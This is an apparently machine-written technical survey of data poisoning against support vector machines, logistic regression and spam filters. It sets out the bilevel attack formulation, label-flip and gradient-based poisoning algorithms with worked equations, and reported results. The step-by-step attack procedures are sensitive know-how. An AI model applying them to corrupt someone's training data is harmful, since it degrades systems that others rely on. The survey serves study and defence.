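# Optimisation-based data poisoning of support vector machines, logistic regression and shallow neural networks

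## Linear classifiers, training data and the attacker's problem

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting model serves the attacker's purposes. A spam filter learns from past mail labelled as spam or legitimate, so a spammer who gets messages into that collection has some influence over what the filter later blocks. From 2012 onwards, researchers developed ways to calculate where to place a small number of examples to do the most damage to a given classifier. Most of this work concerns support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks, because for these models an attacker can work out how moving a single training example changes the trained model.

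Most learning algorithms assume that the training data and the data the classifier receives in use come from the same distribution. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) calls this assumption stationarity. Poisoning exploits the assumption by deliberately making the two distributions differ, whereas ordinary drift violates it only slightly and without intent.

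### How a linear classifier learns

A classifier assigns an input to a class. With two classes, the labels are +1 and −1. The input is a list of numbers $x$, called features. For example, a message might have one feature for each word in the dictionary, equal to 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not. A linear classifier has one weight per feature, collected in a vector $w$, and an offset $b$. It computes the score $s(x) = w^\top x + b$ and outputs its sign. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line when there are two features and a hyperplane when there are many. The weights set the boundary's orientation, and the offset sets its position.

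Training means choosing $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. Practitioners do this by minimising a loss, a smoother substitute for the number of mistakes. The number of mistakes changes in whole steps and stays flat in between, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. Support vector machines (SVMs) use the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y\,s(x))$, and logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, uses the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y\,s(x)})$. The product $y\,s(x)$ is positive when the classifier gets the example right. At a product of 2, the hinge loss is 0 and the logistic loss is about 0.13; at −3, they are 4 and about 3.05. As the product becomes more negative, both losses grow roughly linearly, without limit.

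A poisoner relies on this unlimited rise in the loss. For an example inside the margin or on the wrong side, the gradient of the hinge loss with respect to the weights is $-y\,x$, so the example's influence on the weights is proportional to the norm of $x$. A mislabelled example with extreme feature values can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones. A correctly classified example outside the margin has zero hinge loss and no influence on the weights, whereas under the logistic loss every example has at least a small influence.

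Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, holds the whole thing in check. The training problem then reads

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i,\, w^\top x_i + b\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $n$ the number of examples and $C$ a constant that the designer picks. With a large $C$ the classifier follows the data closely; with a small one the penalty dominates and the weights stay small. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed regularisation as a defence against poisoning, on the grounds that a learner under tighter constraints depends less on the exact data and so leaves an attacker less room. They presented the idea as speculative, and they saw its price: honest data lose influence too.

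With the hinge loss, the formula has a geometric meaning. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, and it equals $1/\|w\|$ when the weights are scaled so that $y\,s(x) = 1$ at that point. Small weights therefore mean a wide margin. Since real classes overlap, the usual "soft-margin" SVM lets some points fall inside the margin or on the wrong side and penalises them with the hinge loss. The solution has the form $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, where each training point has a multiplier $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$. Points beyond the margin on the correct side have a multiplier of 0, and deleting them would change nothing. Points exactly on the margin, the margin support vectors, generally have a value in between, and points that violate the margin have a multiplier of $C$. A poisoning point (a training example that the attacker has crafted or altered) must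 therefore reach or violate the margin to have any effect. Its multiplier cannot exceed $C$, but its contribution to $w$ still grows with the size of its features.

Many classes cannot be separated by a flat boundary, and kernels let an SVM handle them. A kernel $k(x, x')$ computes the dot product that two inputs would have in another space, usually one with far more dimensions, without computing the mapping into that space. SVM training uses the inputs only through dot products, so a kernel can replace every dot product, and the score becomes $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k(x_i, x) + b$. The boundary is flat in the mapped space and curved in the original one. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2/2}$, which is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. Under this kernel an attacker gains little from extreme feature values, because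 a distant point barely affects the scores of ordinary inputs. The attacker also has to plant a real message or file, which is a point in the original space, and cannot insert a point directly in the mapped space.

Both losses and the squared penalty are convex in $w$ and $b$, so their sum is convex too, and every local minimum is a global one. The squared penalty also ensures that only one weight vector attains the minimum. This removes much of the attacker's uncertainty, because the outcome of training depends on the data and the settings, not on a random starting point or the order of the examples. Anyone with the same data and settings can rerun the training and get the same classifier, which is not guaranteed for neural networks.

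### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Its vocabulary comes from Barreno and colleagues, who classified attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first, influence, separates "causative" attacks, which alter the training data and so include all data poisoning, from "exploratory" attacks, which only probe or evade a trained classifier. The second, specificity, ranges from attacks on a single input to attacks on a whole class of inputs. The third is the kind of violation, which is either of integrity, where malicious inputs pass as harmless, or of availability, where the system makes so many errors that its owners switch it off.

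The *goal* of most of the early poisoning work was damage to availability. An indiscriminate attack raises the classifier's error on ordinary inputs in general, and a targeted attack causes errors on particular inputs only, say one competitor's mail. (Backdoor attacks, in which the model errs only when an input carries a chosen pattern, belong mostly to the later story of deep networks.)

Biggio and colleagues define an attacker's *knowledge* by five things the attacker may or may not have: the training set, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and feedback from the deployed classifier. Researchers like to study the worst case, perfect knowledge, because it should give a lower bound on the classifier's performance under attack. That bound holds only if the attacker also finds the best possible attack, which usually cannot be guaranteed for poisoning. An attacker with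 limited knowledge uses substitutes. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) assumed an attacker who knows the victim's training data. They conceded that this is generally unrealistic, but pointed out that the attacker could instead use a surrogate training set from the same distribution. An attacker can also train a surrogate model, compute poisoning points against it, and hope that they transfer to the real one. Security researchers commonly assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the features, since a defence that depends on keeping them secret fails once they leak.

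*Capability* covers how many examples the attacker controls and whether the attacker can add new points, change the features of existing ones, or flip labels. The poisoning budget is the number of poisoning points, usually given as a percentage of the training set. The application often restricts the attacker further. Features may depend on one another, so that changing one alone describes a file that could not exist, and the attacker may have no control over labels.

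An attacker could plausibly gain each of these abilities in a real system. Organisations retrain spam filters on incoming mail, so an attacker can add training data by sending mail. Malware analysts collect samples through public repositories and honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract attacks), and Biggio and colleagues observe that an attacker can feed samples to these even without access to the underlying database. An attacker can influence labels through user feedback. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) gives the example of an adversary who flags every legitimate message as spam while the defender is still gathering data. It also mentions crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where unknown workers supply thousands of labels with weak quality control.

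### Two optimisation problems, one inside the other

Once the threat model is fixed, the attacker's task becomes an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the model ($w$ and $b$ together) and $s_\theta(x)$ for its score. The attacker solves

$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{A}}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{val}}} \ell\big(y,\, s_{\hat\theta}(x)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p} \ell\big(y,\, s_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta).$$

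$D_p$ is the set of poisoning points, which is all the attacker chooses. $\mathcal{A}$ is the collection of sets within the attacker's capability, which is defined by the budget, the permitted range of each feature and any restriction on labels. $D_{\text{tr}}$ is the clean training data. The second line is the victim's ordinary training on the clean and poisoned data together, with a penalty $\Omega$ of strength $\lambda$ (which corresponds to $1/C$ above), and $\hat\theta$ is the resulting model. $D_{\text{val}}$ is a clean validation set that the attacker samples to represent the inputs the classifier will receive in use. The first line measures loss on that set because errors on the poisoning points do not help the attacker. In a targeted attack, the targeted inputs replace $D_{\text{val}}$.

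This is a bilevel problem because the attacker's problem contains the training of the model as a constraint. The poisoning points affect the first line only through $\hat\theta$, so the attacker cannot evaluate a candidate without knowing how it would change the victim's trained model. The inner problem is convex for SVMs and logistic regression, but the outer problem is not, and the validation loss can have several peaks as the position of a poisoning point varies.

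Trying every position is feasible only in toy cases. With two features, Biggio and colleagues could train one SVM for each position in a small square and draw the resulting error surface. With 20 features and ten candidate values for each, there are $10^{20}$ positions, and at a thousand training runs a second the search would take about three billion years for a single point. Restricting the attacker to label flips makes the number of options finite but hardly helps. Xiao and colleagues tried an exhaustive search for the best 20 flips among 300 training examples, which meant more than $7\times10^{30}$ combinations, and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation. No efficient exact method is known for the general problem, since even the simplest linear bilevel problems are strongly NP-hard. The attacks of 2012 and after instead compute the slope of the outer loss and climb it, which leads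 to a good position but not necessarily the best one.

### What came before: a bound, a sphere and a spam filter

Theorists had asked how much bad data a learner can survive long before anyone computed a poisoning point. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), worked in a framework in which a learner must, with high probability, find a rule with error below $\varepsilon$, whatever distribution the examples come from. Each example is genuine with probability $1-\beta$. With probability $\beta$ an adversary supplies it instead, and this adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution and the internal state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li proved that for almost any class of rules worth learning, no algorithm succeeds unless

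$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For 90% accuracy the adversary must control less than about 9% of the data; for 99% accuracy, less than about 1%.

The proof constructs two worlds that the learner cannot tell apart. Two rules disagree on the inputs $u$ and $z$: under rule 1, $u$ is positive and $z$ is negative, and under rule 2 the labels are swapped. In world 1, rule 1 is true, $u$ makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the genuine positive examples, and the adversary inserts $z$ at every opportunity. In world 2, rule 2 is true and $u$ and $z$ swap roles. Among the examples presented as positive, $u$ then appears at rate $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ in world 1 and $\beta$ in world 2, and the rates for $z$ are reversed. These rates are equal when $\beta = (1-\beta)\varepsilon$, that is, when $\beta = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If the negative examples are arranged in the same way,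 the two data streams are identical, so a learner that does well in one world must fail in the other.

More data cannot help, since both streams stay identical however long they run. Learning is possible just under the limit, but it takes many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that at a distance $\Delta$ below the limit the learner needs on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples, where $d$ measures the richness of the class of rules. Random errors are much less harmful. Kearns and Li note that, for some of the same classes, efficient algorithms tolerate random label noise at any constant rate below one half.

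The theorem is of little use to an attacker who faces a particular SVM on particular data. It concerns the worst-case distribution, chosen for the proof, and does not show where to place points when the distribution is less favourable to the attacker. A defender can take little reassurance from it either. Kearns and Li showed that a learner which nearly minimises its number of disagreements with a large enough sample succeeds whenever $\beta < \varepsilon/4$, but that minimisation may take exponential time. An SVM instead minimises the hinge loss, which a few extreme points can dominate.

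It also matters whether the adversary gets a random share of the examples to corrupt, which theorists call malicious noise, or may choose which ones to corrupt, which they call nasty noise. Planting new points resembles malicious noise, while flipping selected labels is a restricted form of nasty noise. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compared what efficient algorithms can achieve under each, and found that the results differ dramatically depending on whether the learner must cope with every distribution or with one fixed distribution.

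Barreno and colleagues described an early case in which the attacker's best strategy can be found exactly. Their victim is an anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of its training data, and that retrains on whatever it has accepted. To make it accept a chosen point outside the sphere, the attacker does best to place points just inside the sphere, on the line from its centre to the chosen point, and to repeat this after each retraining moves the centre. Each accepted point makes the mean harder to move, so the number of attack points needed rises steeply with distance. If the detector starts with $N$ honest points, moving the centre by $D$ radii takes at least $N(e^{D}-1)$ attack points, or about $1.7N$ for one radius and $6.4N$ for two. This algebra works because a mean is simple, but it does not extend to an SVM boundary, which depends on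 a shifting subset of the points.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes the first attack in this report on widely used software, which the team designed by hand. The target was SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the most indicative words into a score for the message. The paper assumes that the attacker controls the body of a message but not its headers, and has no influence over labels, so every attack message enters the training set as spam. If the message contains ordinary words, those words become signs of spam, and the filter sends legitimate mail that uses them to the spam folder.

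An attacker can choose the best words for poisoning the SpamBayes filter without a search, because the words in an attack message do not affect the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. Adding words can therefore only help, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail sends the whole dictionary. With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages (about 1%) built from the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues point out that the percentage of attack messages understates the size of the attack. At 2% of the messages, this attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

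A targeted variant used only words that the attacker expected in one message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words correctly, adding 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 changed how the filter classified 60% of the target messages, though this figure is rough because there were only 20 targets. The team also tried a defence that measures how much each incoming message harms accuracy when added to a small training set, and discards the harmful ones. It caught every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam, but it missed the targeted ones because they affect the classification of a message that has not arrived.

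### Flipping labels

The shortcut that worked on SpamBayes doesn't work for an SVM, because training points interact. The simplest case to study is an attacker who can flip labels but not change features. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) began this line of research with a preliminary investigation, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*. They used heuristics to choose which labels to flip, rather than solving the bilevel problem, and proposed an SVM with a corrected kernel matrix that should tolerate wrong labels better.

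Xiao and colleagues returned to the bilevel problem a year later. They observed that each label flip moves the boundary, so choosing flips one at a time based on the current classifier works poorly. The attacker has to anticipate how training will respond to all the flips together. The exact problem was intractable, so they replaced it with an easier one. They reasoned that a good set of flips produces a training set with high loss under the original classifier and low loss under the retrained one, because the retrained classifier has then fitted the false labels. They therefore minimised the retrained classifier's loss on that set minus the original classifier's loss.

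Their algorithm, ALFA, lists every training example twice, once with the true label and once with the flipped label, and gives each copy a weight between 0 and 1 so that each pair's weights sum to 1. It then alternates between two standard problems: training an SVM on the weighted list with the weights fixed, and, with the SVM fixed, shifting weight within the budget towards the flipped copies whose loss has fallen most compared with the original classifier. It converges after 5 to 10 rounds, and the attacker flips the labels of the examples whose flipped copies have the most weight. On 300 examples this took about three seconds.

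Xiao and colleagues set ALFA against three simpler strategies: flipping labels at random, flipping those nearest the boundary first, and flipping those furthest from it first. On artificial data with 100 training points and 20 flips, ALFA raised the error of an RBF-kernel SVM from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another, while 20 random flips hardly changed it. They then took ten public data sets and measured what share of the labels each strategy must flip to bring the error to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Five of the ten, with 200 training examples each, show the range (all figures are percentages of the training labels):

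| Data set | Linear, random | Linear, furthest first | Linear, ALFA | RBF, random | RBF, furthest first | RBF, ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 43.7 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 31.5 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| covtype | 37.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| dna | 42.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
| letter | 40.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 31.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| satimage | 45.4 | 29.8 | 25.5 | 41.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 |

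With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten sets. Xiao and colleagues claim the same for the linear kernel, but their own figures at this training size do not support the claim. The crude furthest-first rule needed fewer flips than ALFA on four sets and the same number on a fifth, and on dna random flipping needed fewer than either. Flipping the points nearest the boundary was almost always worse than flipping at random, because a soft-margin SVM is designed to tolerate errors there.

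The RBF results also need care, because Xiao and colleagues trained every SVM with the same regularisation constant instead of tuning it to each data set. A classifier that 6.6% of random flips can reduce to guessing, as on covtype, probably had little accuracy to lose. The training sets were also tiny. On a9a, the share of labels ALFA had to flip rose from 7.7% with 100 examples to 14.1% with 300, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to training sets of realistic size. The gap between chosen and random flips under the RBF kernel, often a factor of two or more, does hold up. The SVM with the corrected kernel matrix withstood random flips but still suffered badly under ALFA. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2014), a joint sequel by the two groups, again formalised the optimal attack and solved it by heuristics to keep the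 computation manageable.

Random label flips have served as the baseline ever since because they require no planning, and a more elaborate attack that cannot beat them is not worth its computing time. They are also a natural starting point. When Biggio and colleagues let the attacker move a poisoning point as well as mislabel it, they took an ordinary training example, flipped its label, and followed the gradient from there. The first value on each of their error curves is therefore the error after one random flip.

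## One crafted point against a support vector machine (2012)

To improve on a random label flip, the attacker has to know how the trained SVM would change if the mislabelled point moved slightly. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues showed how to calculate this change from the conditions that every trained SVM satisfies. The attacker can then mount an indiscriminate attack by moving the point in small steps that increase the validation loss.

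Earlier work on poisoning had mostly dealt with simple models, such as the spherical anomaly detector and the word-counting spam filter. In a talk reported in AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), Battista Biggio said the team wanted to know whether poisoning would also work against a more complex classifier, closer to the state of the art. They chose SVMs, which were popular and had a solid theory behind them. Biggio gave the talk when the paper received the Test of Time Award from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had published it ten years earlier (*Test of Time Award*, 2022). The committee credited the paper with starting the thorough study of poisoning. Researchers still build on its formulation of poisoning as a bilevel problem, as in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026).

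### Three groups of training points

The multiplier $\alpha_i$ of each training point depends on where the point lies relative to the margin. Write

$$g_i = y_i\,s(x_i) - 1 = \sum_j Q_{ij}\,\alpha_j + y_i b - 1, \qquad Q_{ij} = y_i y_j\,k(x_i, x_j).$$

The number $g_i$ is positive beyond the margin, zero on it and negative for a violation. The optimality conditions of the training problem, also called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, link this number to the multiplier and so sort the training points into three groups:

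| Group | Position | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | $g_i > 0$ | $\alpha_i = 0$ |
| Margin support vectors | $g_i = 0$ | $0 < \alpha_i < C$ |
| Error support vectors | $g_i < 0$ | $\alpha_i = C$ |

Setting the derivative with respect to the offset $b$ to zero gives one further condition, $\sum_j y_j \alpha_j = 0$, which means that the multipliers of the positive points and those of the negative points have the same total. An error support vector can be on the correct side of the boundary if it is inside the margin.

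Because the training problem is convex, any multipliers and offset that satisfy the conditions solve it. If the attacker moves a point and adjusts the multipliers so that the conditions still hold, the result is a fully trained SVM.

### How the SVM responds when the point moves

Suppose the poisoning point $x_c$ keeps its label $y_c$ and moves slightly along feature $l$. Its kernel values with the other points change, and so do their scores. If the movement is small enough, reserve points stay beyond the margin with a multiplier of 0, and error support vectors still violate the margin with a multiplier of $C$. Margin support vectors lie exactly on the margin, so their multipliers, collected in $\alpha_s$, and the offset $b$ must change to keep $g_i$ at zero for each of them.

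Differentiating these equations, together with the condition on the sum, gives

$$Q_{ss}\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial x_{cl}} + y_s \frac{\partial b}{\partial x_{cl}} + \alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_{cl}} = 0, \qquad y_s^\top \frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial x_{cl}} = 0.$$

Here $y_s$ holds the labels of the margin support vectors, $Q_{ss}$ is the block of $Q$ that relates them to one another, and $Q_{sc}$ is the column that relates them to the poisoning point. The equations are linear, and there are as many of them as unknowns:

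$$\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 0 & y_s^\top \\ y_s & Q_{ss} \end{bmatrix}}_{M} \begin{bmatrix} \partial b/\partial x_{cl} \\ \partial \alpha_s/\partial x_{cl} \end{bmatrix} = -\,\alpha_c \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \partial Q_{sc}/\partial x_{cl} \end{bmatrix}.$$

The solution is the SVM's implicit gradient, the rate at which the trained parameters change as a training point moves. Later attacks use a more general form of it. The matrix $M$ has only one more row than the number of margin support vectors and is the same for every feature, so the attack needs to invert it only once per step, even for an image with hundreds of pixels.

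The attacker wants to raise the hinge loss on the validation set, $L = \sum_k \max(0, -g_k)$. Only the validation points with $g_k < 0$ contribute; call this set $V$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{cl}} = -\sum_{k\in V}\left(\alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_{cl}} + Q_{ks}\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial x_{cl}} + y_k\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_{cl}}\right).$$

The term with $Q_{kc}$ is the direct effect of the movement, because the poisoning point contributes to the score of every validation point and that contribution changes. The other terms come from the response of the margin support vectors and the offset, which can weaken the direct effect or even cancel it. Substituting the solution of the linear system gives the gradient that the attacker follows:

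$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{cl}} = -\,\alpha_c \sum_{k \in V} \left( \frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_{cl}} - \begin{bmatrix} y_k & Q_{ks}\end{bmatrix} M^{-1} \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \partial Q_{sc}/\partial x_{cl}\end{bmatrix} \right).$$

The whole expression is proportional to $\alpha_c$. If the poisoning point ever becomes a reserve point, the gradient is zero and the attack stalls.

With a linear kernel, moving the poisoning point changes the weight vector by $\alpha_c y_c$ times the part of the movement perpendicular to all the differences between margin support vectors. The more margin support vectors there are, the fewer directions remain in which the attacker can tilt the boundary.

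The formula printed in the 2012 paper lacks its leading minus sign, so an attacker who followed it exactly would decrease the objective instead of increasing it. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives a simplified version with the correct sign. The 2012 paper also obtains $M^{-1}$ from $Q_{ss}^{-1}$, which does not exist when a linear SVM has more margin support vectors than features, although $M$ itself may still be invertible. The formula is exact only if the poisoning point violates the margin. If the point lies exactly on the margin, its own condition $g_c = 0$ changes as it moves, and the formula omits the resulting extra terms. A mislabelled point usually lies well on the wrong side of the margin, so this omission should rarely matter.

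Kernels pose no obstacle, because $x_c$ enters the gradient only through the derivatives of kernel values. For the three common kernels these are:

| Kernel | $k(x_i, x_c)$ | Derivative with respect to $x_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x_i^\top x_c$ | $x_i$ |
| Polynomial | $(x_i^\top x_c + R)^p$ | $p\,(x_i^\top x_c + R)^{p-1}\,x_i$ |
| RBF | $e^{-\gamma\lVert x_i - x_c\rVert^2/2}$ | $\gamma\,k(x_i,x_c)\,(x_i - x_c)$ |

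Each derivative is a vector in the original feature space, so the attacker can move an actual input without working in the mapped space. Biggio and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on kernel methods could construct points only in the mapped space.

### The algorithm

The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker trains an SVM on the clean data.
2. The attacker copies a training point from one class and gives the copy the label of the other class.
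3. The attacker adds the copy to the training data and updates the SVM.
4. The attacker computes the gradient of the validation loss, scales it to length 1, and moves the point a small fixed distance along it.
5. If the point has left the permitted range of feature values, the attacker moves it back to the edge of that range.
6. The attacker repeats steps 3 to 5 until the validation loss rises by less than a small threshold.

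The starting position matters because a point that begins too close to the region of the class whose label it carries may become a reserve point and stop moving. The steps have to be small because the gradient is valid only while the three groups stay the same, and it is hard to predict how far the point can move before a group changes. Biggio and colleagues also ruled out a line search, which tries several step lengths and keeps the best, because updating the SVM after a long step can take a lot of computation. Demontis and colleagues used a line search in their later version of the attack, which typically converged after about a hundred iterations.

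Step 3 of the attack uses a method about a decade older, from Cauwenberghs and Poggio's *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*. The method adds a new point to a trained SVM by gradually raising the point's multiplier from 0. As long as the groups stay the same, the offset and the multipliers of the margin support vectors change in proportion to the new multiplier, at rates that follow from the same matrix $M$. The algorithm calculates how far the new multiplier can rise before some point changes group, which happens when a margin support vector's multiplier reaches 0 or $C$, or when a reserve point or an error support vector reaches the margin. It raises the multiplier by that amount, updates the groups and the inverse of $M$, and repeats until the new point reaches the margin or its multiplier reaches $C$.

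This takes a finite number of jumps and gives the same SVM as ordinary training. Cauwenberghs and Poggio report speeds comparable to those of standard methods on data sets of up to several thousand points, with memory use that grows with the square of the number of margin support vectors. The procedure can also run backwards to remove a point, which they used to test how well an SVM classifies each training point when that point is left out. In the poisoning attack, each update starts from the SVM trained on clean data and adds the point at its new position. Biggio and colleagues note in their 2014 chapter that an attacker with enough computing time can instead train a new SVM at every step.

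### A worked example in one dimension

Training a support vector machine with a linear kernel and $C = 1$ on positive points at 1 and 2 and negative points at −1 and −2 gives $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the boundary is at 0. The points at 1 and −1 are margin support vectors with a multiplier of 0.5 each, and the points at 2 and −2 are reserve points.

The attacker now copies the positive point at 2 and labels the copy negative. Raising its multiplier $\alpha_c$ from 0 to 1, as in the incremental method, takes three jumps:

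- Until $\alpha_c = 1/3$ the boundary does not move. The multipliers of the points at 1 and −1 rise to 1 and 2/3, and this exactly offsets the growing influence of the copy.
- At $\alpha_c = 1/3$ the point at 1 has reached the cap and becomes an error support vector. From here $w = 2 - 3\alpha_c$ and $b = 1 - 3\alpha_c$, and the boundary moves to the right.
- At $\alpha_c = 4/9$ the honest point at 2 arrives at the margin, with $w = 2/3$, $b = -1/3$ and the boundary at 0.5. Its multiplier now rises in step with $\alpha_c$, and nothing else changes until $\alpha_c$ reaches 1.

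The mislabelled copy has moved the boundary from 0 to 0.5, and the SVM still classifies all four honest points correctly. To find out where to move the copy next, the attacker solves the linear system. The margin support vectors are now the points at 2 and −1. With primes for derivatives with respect to the position $c$, the system is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 4 & 2 \\ -1 & 2 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} b' \\ \alpha_2' \\ \alpha_{-1}' \end{bmatrix} = -\begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ -2 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix},$$

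and its solution is $b' = 0$ and $\alpha_2' = \alpha_{-1}' = 1/3$. (The lower right block, $Q_{ss}$, has a determinant of zero, so the route through $Q_{ss}^{-1}$ would fail here.) For each unit that the copy moves to the right, it subtracts 1 from the weight directly, while the two margin support vectors add $2 \times \tfrac13 + 1 \times \tfrac13 = 1$. The effects cancel. The gradient of the validation loss is zero for any validation set, and the attack stops where it started.

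The same is true for every $c$ between 1/3 and 10/3, including a copy of the other positive point, at 1. But the cancellation depends on two multipliers that grow with $c$. Both are equal to $(c - \tfrac13)/3$, and at $c = 10/3$ both reach the cap of 1. Beyond that position they cannot compensate any more:

| Position $c$ | Points with $0 < \alpha < C$ | Points with $\alpha = C$ | $w$ | $b$ | Boundary |
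|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −1 | 1, −1 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| between 1/3 and 10/3 | 2, −1 | 1, $c$ | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0.5 |
| 3.5 | none | 1, 2, −1, $c$ | 1/2 | −1/2 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 3.75 | none | 1, 2, −1, $c$ | 1/4 | −3/4 to −1/2 | 2 to 3 |
| 4 | none | 1, 2, −1, $c$ | 0 | −1 | none |

For $c$ between 10/3 and 4, the weight is $4 - c$ and no margin support vectors remain. Training then determines the weight, but the offset can take any value within a range, so the boundary depends on the solver. The matrix $M$ reduces to a single zero, which has no inverse, so the gradient formula cannot be applied. At $c = 4$ the weight is 0 and the offset is −1, so the classifier labels every input negative. If the four honest points also serve as the validation set, the hinge loss is 2/3 throughout the plateau and 4 at $c = 4$.

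A gradient calculated at $c = 3$ does not reflect the collapse that begins a third of a unit further on, because it describes the SVM only while the three groups stay fixed. Taking small steps and updating the groups after each one keeps them current, but it does not get the attacker off a plateau. Complete plateaus like this one should be rare in high dimensions, because the margin support vectors would have to block every direction. With 100 training images of 784 pixels each, they can block at most 99.

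The example also shows why the attack needs a bound on $c$. Every position from 4 onwards does the same damage and leaves the classifier useless, so an attacker who can choose any value can place the point far away without calculating anything. If $c$ must stay within the range of the honest data, from −2 to 2, the boundary never passes an honest point, and the classifier makes no errors on the honest points.

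Biggio and colleagues describe the validation error for a linear kernel as unbounded, and in 2012 they stopped the attack when the point moved too far from the training data. Strictly, the loss is bounded, because the minimum of the training objective cannot exceed its value at $w = 0$ and $b = 0$, which is $C$ times the number of training points. This limits both the weights and the offset. However, the region of high loss can extend outwards without end, so in their 2014 chapter they set a lower and an upper limit for each feature. They also suggested studying bounded losses such as the ramp loss, which stops rising beyond a certain point and so limits the influence of any one example. The training problem would then no longer be convex and would take longer to solve.

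### Two Gaussians and three pairs of digits

Biggio and colleagues first tested the attack on data with two features, where they could compare its path with a map of the error at every position. The two classes followed Gaussian distributions with centres 3 units apart and a variance of 0.6 in each direction. Each class had 25 training points and 500 validation points. The attack started from a random positive point with its label changed to negative.

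With a linear kernel, the point moved to a corner of the permitted square, which ran from −4 to 4 in both features. With an RBF kernel, it stopped at a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which also had the highest classification error on the map. The maps of hinge loss and classification error looked alike, which supports using the hinge loss as a stand-in for the number of mistakes.

The damage in this test was small. On the maps that Biggio and colleagues published, the classification error ranges from about 1% to 6% for the linear kernel and from about 2% to 3.5% for the RBF kernel. The two classes overlap, so even the best possible classifier would get about 2.6% of inputs wrong. A single point therefore raised the RBF classifier's error by at most about 1.5 percentage points, wherever the attacker put it. The test shows that following the gradient leads to good positions for the attacker,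 but not that one point is dangerous.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has $28 \times 28 = 784$ pixels, whose values were scaled to between 0 and 1 and used directly as features. They trained linear SVMs with $C = 1$ to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each SVM had 100 training images, and the attacker had 500 validation images. In the runs shown in the paper, a single poisoning point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the error after a label flip alone. The error was generally higher on the validation images than on the test images. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the smaller validation sample, but some gap is natural because the attacker optimises directly against the validation images.

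The attack made each image look more like the digit it was labelled as. A 7 labelled 1 lost its slant at the bottom and came to resemble a 1. The lower part of a 9 labelled 8 became rounder, and a 4 labelled 0 acquired a ring of noise around its edge.

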